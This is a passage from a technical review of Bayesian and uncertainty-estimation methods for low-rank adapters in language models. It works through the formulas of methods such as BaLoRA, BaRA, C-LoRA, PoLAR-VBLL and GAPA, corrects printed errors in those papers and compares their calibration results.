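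At rank 8, each draw of $\epsilon$ takes eight random numbers. In the example, $Ax$ is $(1.0,\ 0.5)$ and the standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.22. Drawing $\epsilon = (1, -1)$ changes $Ax$ to $(1.14,\ 0.28)$, and $B$ then spreads the noise over the outputs.

For a single activation vector, the result has exactly the same distribution as it would if the whole of $\tilde{A}$ were sampled. For a sequence of tokens, the distribution may differ, because a single sampled $\tilde{A}$ would affect every token and give similar tokens similar noise. If an implementation draws a fresh $\epsilon$ for each token, that correlation disappears, as though each token had its own sample of $\tilde{A}$. Because the later layers are nonlinear, the distribution of the final logits has no closed form, and uncertainty estimates still require several runs of the model.

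### BaLoRA's training objective and the printed KL formula

BaLoRA's training loss combines the NLL for one noise sample with a KL penalty. The prior for each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $c\,A_{ij}^2$, where $c = p/(1-p)$ and $p$ plays the role of a dropout probability. The standard formula for the KL divergence between two Gaussians gives, for each weight,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(\alpha + 1)(1-p)}{p} + \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\alpha - 1\right]$$

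The final formula in Coscia and colleagues' paper has $(1+p)/p$ in the first term where it should have $(1-p)/p$. The last line of their derivation divides $\alpha + 1$ by $p/(1-p)$, which gives the standard result. The correct penalty is smallest at $\alpha = p/(1-p)$, which is 4 when $p$ is 0.8, one of the values they tried. The printed penalty is smallest at $\alpha = p/(1+p)$, which is 0.44 for the same $p$. An implementation based on the printed formula would therefore push $\alpha$ towards values that give much less noise.

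The weight $A_{ij}$ cancels out of the formula because the posterior and the prior both scale with it. So the penalty affects only $\alpha$ and, unlike the penalty in BLoB, doesn't pull the adapter's weights towards zero.

Coscia and colleagues then divide the penalty by the number of weights and by its maximum value, so that it never exceeds one. Some rescaling is necessary, as it was in BLoB. For an $A$ of rank 32 with 4,096 inputs, $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.04$ give a KL divergence of about 214,000 for one layer and one question. But the rescaled objective is no longer the ELBO. The exact KL divergence also grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches zero, so the rescaling only makes sense if $\alpha$ stays within some range.

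At test time, BaLoRA has a deterministic mode and a sampling mode. The deterministic mode uses the mean weights, which can be merged into $W_0$ as in plain LoRA. It needs neither the frozen copy nor the small network, but its confidence comes from a single point estimate of the weights, used for every input. Noise during training may have improved that estimate, but $\alpha(x)$ doesn't affect the answer in this mode. The sampling mode runs the model repeatedly with noise and uses the mean and variance of the outputs. Coscia and colleagues used 100 runs in a test on material properties.

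### BaRA: a global and a local factor for each component

The method of *BaRA* replaces the numbers in $Ax$ with products of two positive random factors:

$$h = W_0x + B\bigl(\Phi \odot \theta(x)\bigr)$$

$\Phi$ contains one global factor for each of the $r$ components, with the same distribution for all inputs. $\theta(x)$ contains one local factor per component, with a distribution that depends on the input. A component contributes strongly only if both of its factors are large. Suppose the global factors of two components have means of 1.0 and 0.5, and the local factors for one token have means of 0.8 and 0.1. The products average 0.80 and 0.05, so almost all of the contribution for that token comes from the first component. If another token has a local mean of 0.9 for the second component, that product averages 0.45 and the second component contributes substantially.

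BaRA adapts the rank in this sense. The paper's sparsity analysis treats values below 0.1 as inactive, so the first token has an effective rank of 1. But the factors are never exactly zero, and the layer still computes every component.

Both factors follow a Weibull distribution, which covers positive numbers only and has a shape $k$ and a scale $\lambda$. To sample from it, one draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

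$$\lambda\,\bigl(-\ln(1-u)\bigr)^{1/k}$$

The shape $k$ determines the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, which is 1 when $k = 1$, 0.52 when $k = 2$, and 0.12 when $k = 10$. For the local factors, $k$ is the softplus of $A_kx$, where $A_k$ is a trained matrix, and a second matrix $A_\lambda$ sets the scale in a similar way. The input therefore controls both the typical strength of a component and its relative spread. The global factors use trained constants in place of $A_kx$ and $A_\lambda x$.

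The priors are Gamma distributions, which also cover only positive numbers. Gradients through Gamma samples tend to be noisy, so BaRA uses the Weibull distribution to approximate the posterior. In the sampling formula above, all the randomness comes from $u$, as the reparameterisation trick requires.

### The printed scale formula

According to *BaRA*, the mean of each local factor is $m = \mathrm{softplus}(A_\lambda x)$. The mean of a Weibull distribution is $\lambda\,\Gamma(1 + 1/k)$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The scale should therefore be

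$$\lambda = \frac{m}{\Gamma(1 + 1/k)}$$

The paper prints $\exp(1 + 1/k)$ in the denominator. Its training algorithm has no denominator at all and sets $\lambda = m$. The three versions give different means:

| Shape $k$ | Correct formula | Printed formula | Training algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $m$ | 0.10$m$ | 2.00$m$ |
| 1 | $m$ | 0.14$m$ | 1.00$m$ |
| 2 | $m$ | 0.20$m$ | 0.89$m$ |
| 10 | $m$ | 0.32$m$ | 0.95$m$ |

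The printed formula may be a garbled version of $\exp(\ln\Gamma(1+1/k))$, a common way to compute the gamma function in code. The error changes with $k$, which changes with the input, so $B$ can't compensate simply by growing, as it could for a constant error. The error matters most if one replaces the random factors with their supposed means to avoid sampling.

### BaRA's prior, training and prediction

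The training loss for BaRA has a KL term for each example's local factors and a single one for the global factors, so it combines the arrangements in C-LoRA and BLoB:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[-\mathbb{E}\ln p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta_i, \Phi) + \beta_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta_i \mid x_i)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr)\Bigr] + \beta_\Phi\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\Phi)\,\|\,p(\Phi)\bigr)$$

The case for a Gamma prior is that a shape below 1 puts much of the probability near zero and so switches off unnecessary components. In the main experiments, though, the shape and the rate are both 1. Under that prior a factor has only a 9.5% chance of being below 0.1, compared with 35% for a shape of 0.5. For a Weibull posterior, the KL divergence from this prior is

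$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{k} - 1\right) - \ln\lambda + \ln k + \lambda\,\Gamma\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right) - 1$$

where $\gamma \approx 0.577$. It is zero when $k$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, which gives a mean of 1. The penalty therefore pulls every factor towards an average of 1, not towards zero. Any sparsity that appears has to come mostly from fitting the data. This fits the explanation in *BaRA* for why the choice of prior makes little difference, which is that the KL terms have much less weight than the NLL.

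Replacing $Ax$ with positive factors has two further effects. First, each component in BaRA can move the output in only one direction along its column of $B$, so covering both directions takes two components. A single component is enough in a plain adapter, because the entries of $Ax$ can be positive or negative. Second, BaRA still contributes a mean and some noise when the projections of the input are zero, because the softplus of zero is about 0.69, while C-LoRA would contribute neither.

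*BaRA* also gives a theorem that bounds the gap between training and test error by the average effective rank instead of the maximum rank. The theorem covers updates of the form $B\,\mathrm{diag}(\Phi \odot \theta(x))\,Ax$, where the random factors multiply $Ax$. The trained method replaces $Ax$ with those factors, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

BaRA makes a Bayesian prediction by averaging over random draws of both factors. Using their means instead gives a deterministic adapter, but the update is a nonlinear function of the input, so it cannot be merged into $W_0$, as in C-LoRA's mean-only version.

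### Conditioning on a dataset instead of one input

Amortised Bayesian meta-learning also adapts a weight distribution to new data, but to a small dataset and not to an individual question. Zhang, Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models*, train on many tasks so that the model can adapt to a new one from a few examples. Their method, ABMLL, has a global distribution over weights and a task-specific distribution that starts from it. Each has a mean and a variance for every entry of an adapted weight matrix:

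$$W \sim \mathcal{N}(W_0 + B_\mu A_\mu,\ \sigma^2), \qquad \ln\sigma^2 = B_\sigma A_\sigma + c$$

ABMLL uses four pairs of thin matrices because each of its two distributions has two adapters. For each training task, it takes five gradient steps on the task-specific distribution and then one on the global distribution. The loss is the NLL plus two KL terms, one keeping the task-specific distribution close to the global one and the other keeping the global distribution close to a prior. Zhang, Snell and Griffiths multiply the KL terms by only $10^{-8}$ because these terms cover so many weights.

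The constant $c$ sets the initial noise, and its printed value of $e^{-20}$ looks like another error. If $B_\sigma$ starts at zero, as $B$ does in an ordinary adapter, that value gives every weight a standard deviation of about 1, which would overwhelm the pretrained weights. With $c = -20$, the standard deviation would be about 0.00005.

On an unseen dataset, ABMLL takes five gradient steps, each on a batch of two labelled examples, and then answers the remaining questions with a single weight sample. "Amortised" means that the tasks share parameters, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of tasks. C-LoRA's network outputs a new weight distribution for each input, whereas ABMLL needs labelled examples and further training to change its distribution. After adapting, ABMLL uses the same distribution for every question in the dataset. Because it draws only one sample, it can't average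 predictions across different weights, which would lower its confidence where they disagree.

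## What an input-dependent weight distribution measures

Ordinary Bayesian inference uses the same weight distribution for every question, because a question without its answer gives no information about the weights. C-LoRA, BaLoRA and BaRA vary the distribution with the question, so they need a different probability model, and that model determines what the distribution's spread means. C-LoRA's training loss can favour a smaller spread on ambiguous questions than on clear ones, although Rahmati and colleagues say that the spread represents ambiguity in the data.

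### Why a new question leaves the posterior unchanged

Zhou and Levine (2021), in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*, describe the usual model for supervised learning. One process generates the inputs, another generates the labels from the inputs and the weights $\theta$, and the two have independent parameters. For a new input $x^*$ without a label, Bayes' rule gives

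$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}, x^*) = \frac{p(x^* \mid \theta, \mathcal{D})\,p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}{p(x^* \mid \mathcal{D})} = p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$$

The weights don't affect which questions are asked, so $p(x^* \mid \theta, \mathcal{D})$ equals $p(x^* \mid \mathcal{D})$ and the two cancel. Without the correct answer, the glacier question doesn't show whether an adapter that answers B is better than one that answers A.

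A new input can change predictive uncertainty even though it doesn't change the posterior over the weights. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, conclude that it can't, but their own motivating example shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose one feature in a logistic regression equals 1 in every training example. The data then determine only the sum of its weight $w$ and the intercept $b$. If both have a prior variance of 1 and the data fix the sum exactly, $w$ still has a variance of 0.5. When the feature is 1 in a new input, the logit has no variance. When it is 4, the logit is $4w + b$, or $3w$ plus the known sum, so its variance is 4.5 under the same posterior.

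### Assumptions that link the input to the weights

A new input can change the posterior if the model links inputs to weights. Zhou and Levine assume that test inputs have clear but unknown labels, so they favour weights that make confident predictions on them. Slavutsky and Blei use a prior that favours weights whose predictions on the new input are spread evenly over the possible answers.

The same unlabelled question can shift the posterior over the weights in opposite directions, depending on the assumptions. Suppose one setting of the weights has a confidence of 0.5 on a new two-option question and another has 0.99. Under Zhou and Levine's assumption, with its strength set to 1, seeing the question raises the odds of the confident setting over the unsure one by a factor of 1.9. Under Slavutsky and Blei's prior, it raises the odds of the unsure setting over the confident one by a factor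 of 25.

Zhou and Levine recognise that their assumption can make any single model overconfident, so they adapt several models and average their predictions. If the models are each confident in a different answer, the average is uncertain.

### Input Adaptive Bayesian Model Averaging

Slavutsky, Salazar and Blei (2025), in *Input Adaptive Bayesian Model Averaging*, use the same kind of prior to combine finished models. Ordinary Bayesian model averaging gives each model one weight for all inputs. Their method assumes that a random selector picks a model $J(x)$ for each input, and that this model generates the label. The prediction averages over the selector's possible choices:

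$$\hat{p}(y) = w_1(x)\,f_1(y \mid x) + \dots + w_m(x)\,f_m(y \mid x)$$

Here $f_j$ is the prediction of model $j$, and $w_j(x)$ is the posterior probability that the selector picks that model for this input.

The prior probability of model $j$ is proportional to $\exp(C_j + \ell_j(x))$, where $\ell_j(x) = \sum_y \ln f_j(y \mid x)$ and $C_j$ is the sum of $\ell_j$ over the training inputs. Because the prior depends on $x$, the weights can also depend on $x$.

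In the paper's example, two logistic models give the first option a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\beta x})$. Model 2 has a slope of $\beta = 1$, so its probability at $x = 1$ is 0.73. The prior odds are five to one in favour of model 1, and the averages below use only these prior weights.

| Slope of model 1 | Confidence of model 1 | Adapted weight of model 1 | Average with fixed weights | Average with adapted weights |
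|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.003 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

Model 1 gets less weight as it becomes more confident. Under the printed formula, though, the training inputs alone could never give model 1 the larger weight, because the steeper model is at least as confident on every input. Model 1's five-to-one lead would have to come from the training labels.

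Slavutsky and colleagues train a network to approximate the posterior weights, and test the method on simulated and tabular data but not on language models. On the credit-g dataset, their method had an accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 64.8% for ordinary Bayesian model averaging, and both had an expected calibration error of about 17.5%. The accuracies varied between runs by about four percentage points.

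They also prove that the expected log-likelihood comes close to that of any rule that picks one model per input. The shortfall is at most the average of $-\ln \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the model that the rule picks. If that weight is always 0.5, for example, the shortfall is at most 0.69. But the proof uses only the fact that a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. The same guarantee holds for any positive weights, so it doesn't support choosing this particular prior.

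### A hidden variable for each question

C-LoRA doesn't assume that the question reveals anything about shared weights. Its model has a separate random matrix $E_i$ for every example, always with the same prior:

$$p(y_i \mid x_i) = \int p(y_i \mid x_i, E_i)\,p(E_i)\,dE_i$$

An ordinary weight has one unknown value that applies to all questions. Here, each question has its own $E_i$, which is more like an unrecorded fact about that question, so the independence argument doesn't rule the method out.

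Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues had already studied networks of this type in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017). These networks take a random number $z_n$ along with each input $x_n$ and have a distribution over their weights. In *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez give the example of a patient whose response to treatment depends on measured blood pressure and unmeasured stress. Data from more patients would narrow the weight distribution but wouldn't reveal the next patient's stress level. The random number $z_n$ therefore represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the weight distribution represents epistemic uncertainty.

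Rahmati and colleagues interpret $E$ in the same way. They say that C-LoRA models only aleatoric uncertainty, and that making $A$ or $B$ random or putting a prior on the small network's weights could add epistemic uncertainty. This defence is coherent, but C-LoRA still leaves out the uncertainty that matters most with 512 training examples. It uses point estimates for $A$, $B$ and the small network, so it doesn't represent how poorly a small dataset determines them.

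*BaRA* includes both kinds, with the global factors $\Phi$ for epistemic uncertainty and the local factors $\theta(x)$ for aleatoric uncertainty. The fit to each training answer depends only on the distribution of the product $\Phi \odot \theta(x)$, so it doesn't show which factor the noise is in, and the KL terms determine how the noise is divided. Narrowing $\Phi$ incurs one KL penalty, while narrowing $\theta$ on every question incurs one per example, so with equal penalty weights, training tends to narrow $\Phi$ and leave the noise in $\theta$. More data then reduces the part that *BaRA* calls epistemic, but the user can shift the division by changing the penalty weights.

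### Ambiguous questions can get less spread

A model doesn't need random weights to express ambiguity between answer options. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who is very certain that the chance of rain is 50%. Similarly, a plain adapter can express the ambiguity in "Anna told Maria that _ had won" by giving each name a probability of 0.5.

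Hidden variables are more useful when the output is a continuous number than when it is one of four letters, because a softmax over four letters can already represent any probabilities for them. In one of Depeweg and colleagues' tests, the output is near $10\sin x$ half of the time and near $10\cos x$ otherwise, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, model noise that depends on the input in tasks such as estimating depth from images.

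C-LoRA's spread could still be larger on ambiguous questions. The following calculation, which isn't in the C-LoRA paper, works out what the paper's loss favours in the simplest possible case. Suppose a question has two options and the layer has a single random number $e$ with prior variance 1. The logit gap changes by 4 for each unit of $e$. The learned distribution of $e$ is a Gaussian with variance $v$, and at its mean the likelier option has probability $p$. Assume the mean is fixed and the small network can give this question whatever variance minimises the loss.

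The curvature of the NLL with respect to the logit gap is $p(1-p)$, whichever answer is correct. With respect to $e$, it is $4^2 = 16$ times as large. Taking the curvature at the mean, the part of the loss that depends on $v$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,16\,p(1-p)\,v + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(v - 1 - \ln v)$$

The first term is the cost of noise to the data fit, and the second is the KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

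$$v = \frac{1}{1 + 16\,p(1-p)}$$

| $p$ at the mean | Best variance of $e$ | Variance of the logit gap | Confidence after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 4.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 13.8 | 0.87 |

The ambiguous question gets the smallest spread. At $p = 0.5$, small changes in the logit gap have a large effect on the probabilities, so noise substantially increases the expected NLL. A variance of 0.20 raises it from 0.69 to about 1.00, while the averaged prediction stays at 0.50. At $p = 0.99$, the probabilities barely respond to small changes in the gap, so the KL penalty can keep the variance close to the prior's.

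Taking the curvature at the mean exaggerates the difference, because wide noise also produces logit gaps at which the model is less confident. Averaging the curvature over the spread changes the two extreme variances from 0.20 and 0.86 to about 0.31 and 0.57, but keeps their order. The best variance also depends on the slope. If the confident question had a slope of 20 instead of 4, its best variance would also be about 0.20, though its logit gap would vary even more.

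C-LoRA has many random numbers in each layer, its means change during training, and one small network per layer has to handle every question. The calculation therefore doesn't prove that a trained C-LoRA gives ambiguous questions less spread, only that a large spread doesn't necessarily indicate ambiguity. One could test how ambiguity affects the spread by comparing the spread of the logits on the sentence about Anna and Maria with and without an earlier sentence that settles who won.

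The noise may still improve calibration for a different reason. In the table, it lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.87 and leaves 0.50 unchanged. That helps if the model is overconfident, whether or not the questions are ambiguous.

### Sampling the learned distribution at test time

Depeweg and colleagues draw the hidden variable for a new input from its prior, because they don't have the answer that would provide information about that variable. C-LoRA's model as written would also require sampling from the prior, but Rahmati and colleagues sample from the learned distribution $q(E \mid x)$ instead.

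The two can differ considerably. In the ambiguous question example, with a prior mean of zero, $e$ would have a mean of 0.73 or −0.73, depending on the answer, and a variance of 0.47 if the correct answer were known. Averaging over the two equally likely answers gives the prior, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The learned distribution can't depend on the answer, so it is concentrated on values that are tolerable for both. Its variance is only about 0.2 to 0.3, which is smaller than the correct variance both before and after the answer is known.

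However, sampling the prior can give wrong predictions even when the model fits the training data. In one of Yacoby and colleagues' examples, the output for positive values is $W(x + z)$, where $z$ is the hidden variable. Suppose the true weight is 2. A weight of 4 fits the training data equally well if each $z$ becomes $0.5z - 0.5x$. With $x = 3$ and an original $z$ of 0.1, both weights give 6.2. But for a new input with $x = 3$ and $z$ at its prior mean of zero, the true weight predicts 6 and the other predicts 12. The fitted hidden variables depend on $x$, although the model treats them as independent of it. Yacoby and colleagues prove that the most probable fit can favour such solutions even as the amount of data grows. They address this by enforcing the independence during training.

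In C-LoRA, $A$ and $B$ only ever train with matrices drawn from the learned distribution, so prior samples could cause similar errors at test time. Sampling $q(E \mid x)$ is therefore a reasonable choice, and it has a justification that doesn't require Bayesian inference over $E$:

$$-\ln \mathbb{E}_{q(E \mid x)}\bigl[p(y \mid x, E)\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}_{q(E \mid x)}\bigl[-\ln p(y \mid x, E)\bigr]$$

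The left side is the NLL of the averaged prediction that C-LoRA makes at test time, if it draws enough samples, and the right side is the data term in its training loss. Training therefore lowers an upper bound on that NLL, while the KL term keeps the noise from vanishing. On this reading, C-LoRA is a network with learned, input-dependent noise, and its prior is only a penalty. *BaRA* has the same mismatch, since the prior for its local factors does not depend on the input but its prediction formula conditions those factors on it.

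### Problems with the aleatoric-epistemic split

Calling C-LoRA's spread aleatoric also affects how to score it. Epistemic uncertainty is usually measured by the disagreement between sampled models, which in C-LoRA would include the noise in $E$. Depeweg and colleagues instead average over the hidden variable before comparing weight samples. Because C-LoRA's $A$, $B$ and small network are fixed, averaging over $E$ in this way would leave zero epistemic uncertainty on every question, including questions unlike anything in its training data.

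*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* traces much of this confusion to the word "aleatoric", which researchers use for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data and the average uncertainty of the sampled models. Each of these can differ from the uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited training data. The paper also criticises the common claim that only epistemic uncertainty increases on unfamiliar inputs.

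*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty can contradict its usual definition as reducible uncertainty. In the paper's example, every training input is 0, and its labels are fair coin flips. The label for input 1 is set by a separate hidden coin flip, made once. Before anyone sees that label, the usual measure classifies all the uncertainty about it as epistemic, because knowing the hidden flip would remove the uncertainty. Yet no amount of training data at input 0 would reduce this uncertainty, while a single label at input 1 would eliminate it.

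Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere would reduce. The boundary is gradual when relevant examples are rare rather than absent. If they make up a share $\eta$ of the data, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $1/\eta$. A type of question that appears once in 10,000 examples will probably be missing from a training set of 640.

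A network that computes the spread from the input has the same problem, because it has to extrapolate to question types that are absent from its training data. Slavutsky and Blei try to address this by training their network on many small random samples of the training data, each with a different input distribution. They prove that such samples can approximate unseen shifts, but the samples still contain only inputs from the original dataset.

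*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and having a person check the answer has a loss of 0.2. If the model's confidence is 0.99, the best action is to use the answer, with an expected loss of 0.01. If it is 0.50, the best action is to ask for a check, with a loss of 0.2, whether the low confidence comes from an ambiguous question or from gaps in the model's knowledge. The cause matters if the user can also obtain more training labels, because the useful quantity is then how much labels from a particular source would reduce the expected loss.

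## Uncertainty from the last layer, the activations or the routing

When an adapter's weights are random, each sample changes what the later layers receive, so averaging over ten samples takes ten runs of the model. Some newer methods put the randomness elsewhere and need only one run. PoLAR-VBLL puts it in the output weights, GAPA in the activations, and VMoER in the choice of which parts of the network process each token.

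### PoLAR-VBLL: a distribution over the output weights

The last layer of a language model multiplies a feature vector $\phi(x)$, which the rest of the network computes from the question, by a weight vector $\theta_c$ for each answer $c$. Xiang, Li and Lu (2026), in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, keep everything below this layer deterministic. Each $\theta_c$ gets a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $S_c$. For a given question the features are constants, so the variance of the logit $z_c = \theta_c^\top\phi(x)$ is

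$$\mathrm{Var}(z_c) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\bigl((\theta_c - \mu_c)^\top\phi(x)\bigr)^2\bigr] = \phi(x)^\top\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\theta_c-\mu_c)(\theta_c-\mu_c)^\top\bigr]\,\phi(x) = \phi(x)^\top S_c\,\phi(x)$$

This is the last-layer case of the formula behind Laplace-LoRA, and here it is exact because the logit is linear in the random weights.

$S_c$ is the same for every question, and training decides in which directions it is narrow. Setting the derivative of the training objective to zero gives

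$$S_c^{-1} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}I + \sum_n \tilde p_{nc}\,\phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the prior variance and $\tilde p_{nc}$ is roughly the probability that the model gives answer $c$ on training question $n$. Each training question narrows the distribution along its own features. Suppose there are two features, $\sigma^2 = 1$, every training question has the features (1, 0), and the $\tilde p_{nc}$ add up to 99. The variances in $S_c$ are then 0.01 and 1. A new question with features (1, 0) gets a logit variance of 0.01, one with (0.8, 0.6) gets 0.37, and one with (0, 1) gets 1.

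Training needs no sampling either. The expected NLL has no closed form, but Xiang and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that does. If the logits have means $m_c$ and variances $v_c$, and the right answer is $y$, the bound for one question is

$$-m_y + \ln\sum_c e^{\,m_c + v_c/2}$$

To test how tight the bound is, they compared it with an estimate from 50 samples. The gap fell from 8.27 at the start to 0.35 or less from step 50 onwards. However, the bound was below the estimate in six of the eight later comparisons, and an upper bound should never be below the exact value. Sampling error, or some other difference between the two calculations, must therefore be about as large as the gap.

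### Why the features must not collapse

The last layer can give two questions different variances only if their features differ. If the network maps both a familiar science question and an unusual legal one to (1, 0), both get a variance of 0.01, and any other choice of $S_c$ would also give them equal variances. The training loss encourages such a collapse to some extent, because it rises with $v_c$, and the network can lower $v_c$ by turning its features towards directions in which $S_c$ is already narrow.

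Xiang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to ordinary adapters, whose updates tend to act in very few directions. They measure this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values of the update divided by the largest one squared. Singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.2, while three equal values give 3. Ordinary adapters averaged 1.53. The alternative, PoLAR, writes the update as

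$$\Delta W = U\Lambda V^\top, \qquad U^\top U = V^\top V = I$$

so the columns of $U$ are perpendicular and have length 1, as do those of $V$. A penalty during training keeps them close to this, which is much faster than correcting them exactly after each step. PoLAR's stable rank averaged 2.86.

The constraint encourages a higher stable rank but can't guarantee one. $\Delta W$ has the same singular values as $\Lambda$, which is unconstrained, so $\Lambda = \mathrm{diag}(3, 0.1)$ still gives a stable rank of about 1. A low stable rank also doesn't imply collapsed features, because the frozen matrix $W_0$ still passes on many directions. A direct comparison on Winogrande-small is better evidence for PoLAR, which gave higher accuracy and lower ECE and NLL than LoRA and two other adapters when all four used the same random last layer. But PoLAR doesn't improve calibration by itself. With point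 estimates for all weights, the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B on Winogrande-medium was 18.6% with PoLAR and 15.5% with LoRA.

### Results for PoLAR-VBLL

At test time the model computes $\phi(x)$ once and draws ten sets of output weights. Each set requires only one dot product per answer. A test on ARC-Easy took 12 seconds, compared with 89 for BLoB.

Xiang and colleagues also propose an optional Laplace step, which keeps the trained means and replaces each $S_c$ with a covariance computed from the curvature at those means. The paper describes this curvature as exact in one place, Kronecker-factored in another and diagonal in a third. A diagonal version would discard the feature correlations learned in $S_c$.

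They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on six datasets, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The table gives the ECE in percent.

| Dataset | BLoB | TFB | PoLAR-VBLL, no Laplace step | PoLAR-VBLL, with Laplace step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 5.8 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| Winogrande-medium | 3.9 | 3.3 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.3 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.7 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
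| OpenBookQA | 5.3 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| BoolQ | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The full method does well here, and on Winogrande-medium it was also more accurate than BLoB (83.0% against 79.3%). On Winogrande, the Laplace step more than halved the ECE, and without it the method did worse than both BLoB and TFB. These results don't fit Xiang and colleagues' description of the variational training as the primary driver of calibration and the Laplace step as an incremental refinement. The step also helped under distribution shift. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, the ECE on college chemistry was 15.1% without the step and 10.3% with it, compared with 13.2% for BLoB and 17.8% for TFB.

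On LLaMA2-7B, the full method had a lower ECE than BLoB on three of four datasets but a higher NLL on three of four. On ARC-Challenge it was more accurate (70.9% against 68.8%) and had a lower ECE (7.4% against 9.6%), but its NLL was higher (0.91 against 0.78). This suggests that its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy but it still gave some correct answers very low probabilities. The paper doesn't test whether the variance is larger on the questions the model gets wrong.

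The method also treats the adapter's weights as known exactly, even though they were trained on only 640 examples. As in the output-layer version of Laplace-LoRA, a wider distribution over the last layer's weights can make up for the variance missing from the lower layers, but it can't recover how that variance differed between questions with similar features.

### GAPA: Gaussian processes in place of activation functions

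*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) describes GAPA, which replaces the activation function in selected layers of a trained model with a Gaussian process, without changing any of its weights. An earlier version, described in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2025), did this only in the first layer and only for regression.

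Let $g$ be the original activation function, such as ReLU, and let $z$ be the vector that enters it. The Gaussian process has $g$ as its prior mean. The method then runs training texts through the model, stores their vectors $\tilde Z$, and conditions the process on the values $g(\tilde Z)$. These values match the prior mean exactly, so there is nothing to correct:

$$\mu(z) = g(z) + k(z,\tilde Z)\,\bigl[K + \sigma_n^2 I\bigr]^{-1}\bigl(g(\tilde Z) - g(\tilde Z)\bigr) = g(z)$$

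Here $k$ is the kernel, which measures the similarity of two vectors, $K$ contains the similarities between the stored vectors, and $\sigma_n^2$ is a tiny constant for numerical stability. The mean stays the same for every input, but the variance does not:

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = k(z,z) - k(z,\tilde Z)\,\bigl[K + \sigma_n^2 I\bigr]^{-1}k(\tilde Z, z)$$

The kernel is $c^2\exp(-\lVert z - z'\rVert^2/2\ell^2)$. With a single stored vector at distance $d$ and no noise, the variance is $c^2(1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2})$. If $c$ and $\ell$ are both 1, the variance is 0 at the stored vector, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2.

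The variance is better understood as a distance from the training activations, in a form that the rest of the network can process. Bergna and colleagues call it epistemic uncertainty, but ReLU's output for any given input is known exactly. The variance uses no labels, so it contains no information about which training questions the model got wrong.

### Making GAPA affordable

For the language model experiment, Bergna and colleagues recorded about 12 million vectors per layer. An exact calculation would need a similarity matrix with 144 trillion entries, so they use several shortcuts:

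- *k*-means clustering compresses the stored vectors into a smaller set of cluster centres, 100,000 in one of the tests.
- For each new vector, the method uses only the 50 nearest centres, which leaves a 50 by 50 matrix to invert.
- Each neuron has its own variance, with no correlations between neurons.
- Simple statistics set the kernel, with no training. The length scale $\ell$ is the median distance between training vectors, and $c$ is the standard deviation of the neuron's input.

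The GAPA paper proves that using fewer centres never lowers the variance, so the second shortcut can only make the model look more uncertain. The proof doesn't cover the clustering. A cluster centre can lie in a gap between training vectors, and GAPA would assign a low variance there.

The variance then has to get from the activations to the logits. A linear layer multiplies each input's variance by its squared weight and adds up the results. If an output is $2h_1 - h_2$ and the two activations have variances of 0.1 and 0.2, its variance is $4 \times 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6$. This assumes that $h_1$ and $h_2$ vary independently. If they moved together perfectly, the true variance would be only 0.03. A nonlinear function multiplies the variance by its squared slope at the mean, and RMSNorm divides the variance by the vector's mean square.

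Variance is harder to propagate through attention layers because it affects both the attention weights and the values they combine. Bergna and colleagues keep the attention weights fixed and propagate only the variance of the values. They also derived rules for treating the weights as uncertain, but found that the variances could then grow quickly from layer to layer.

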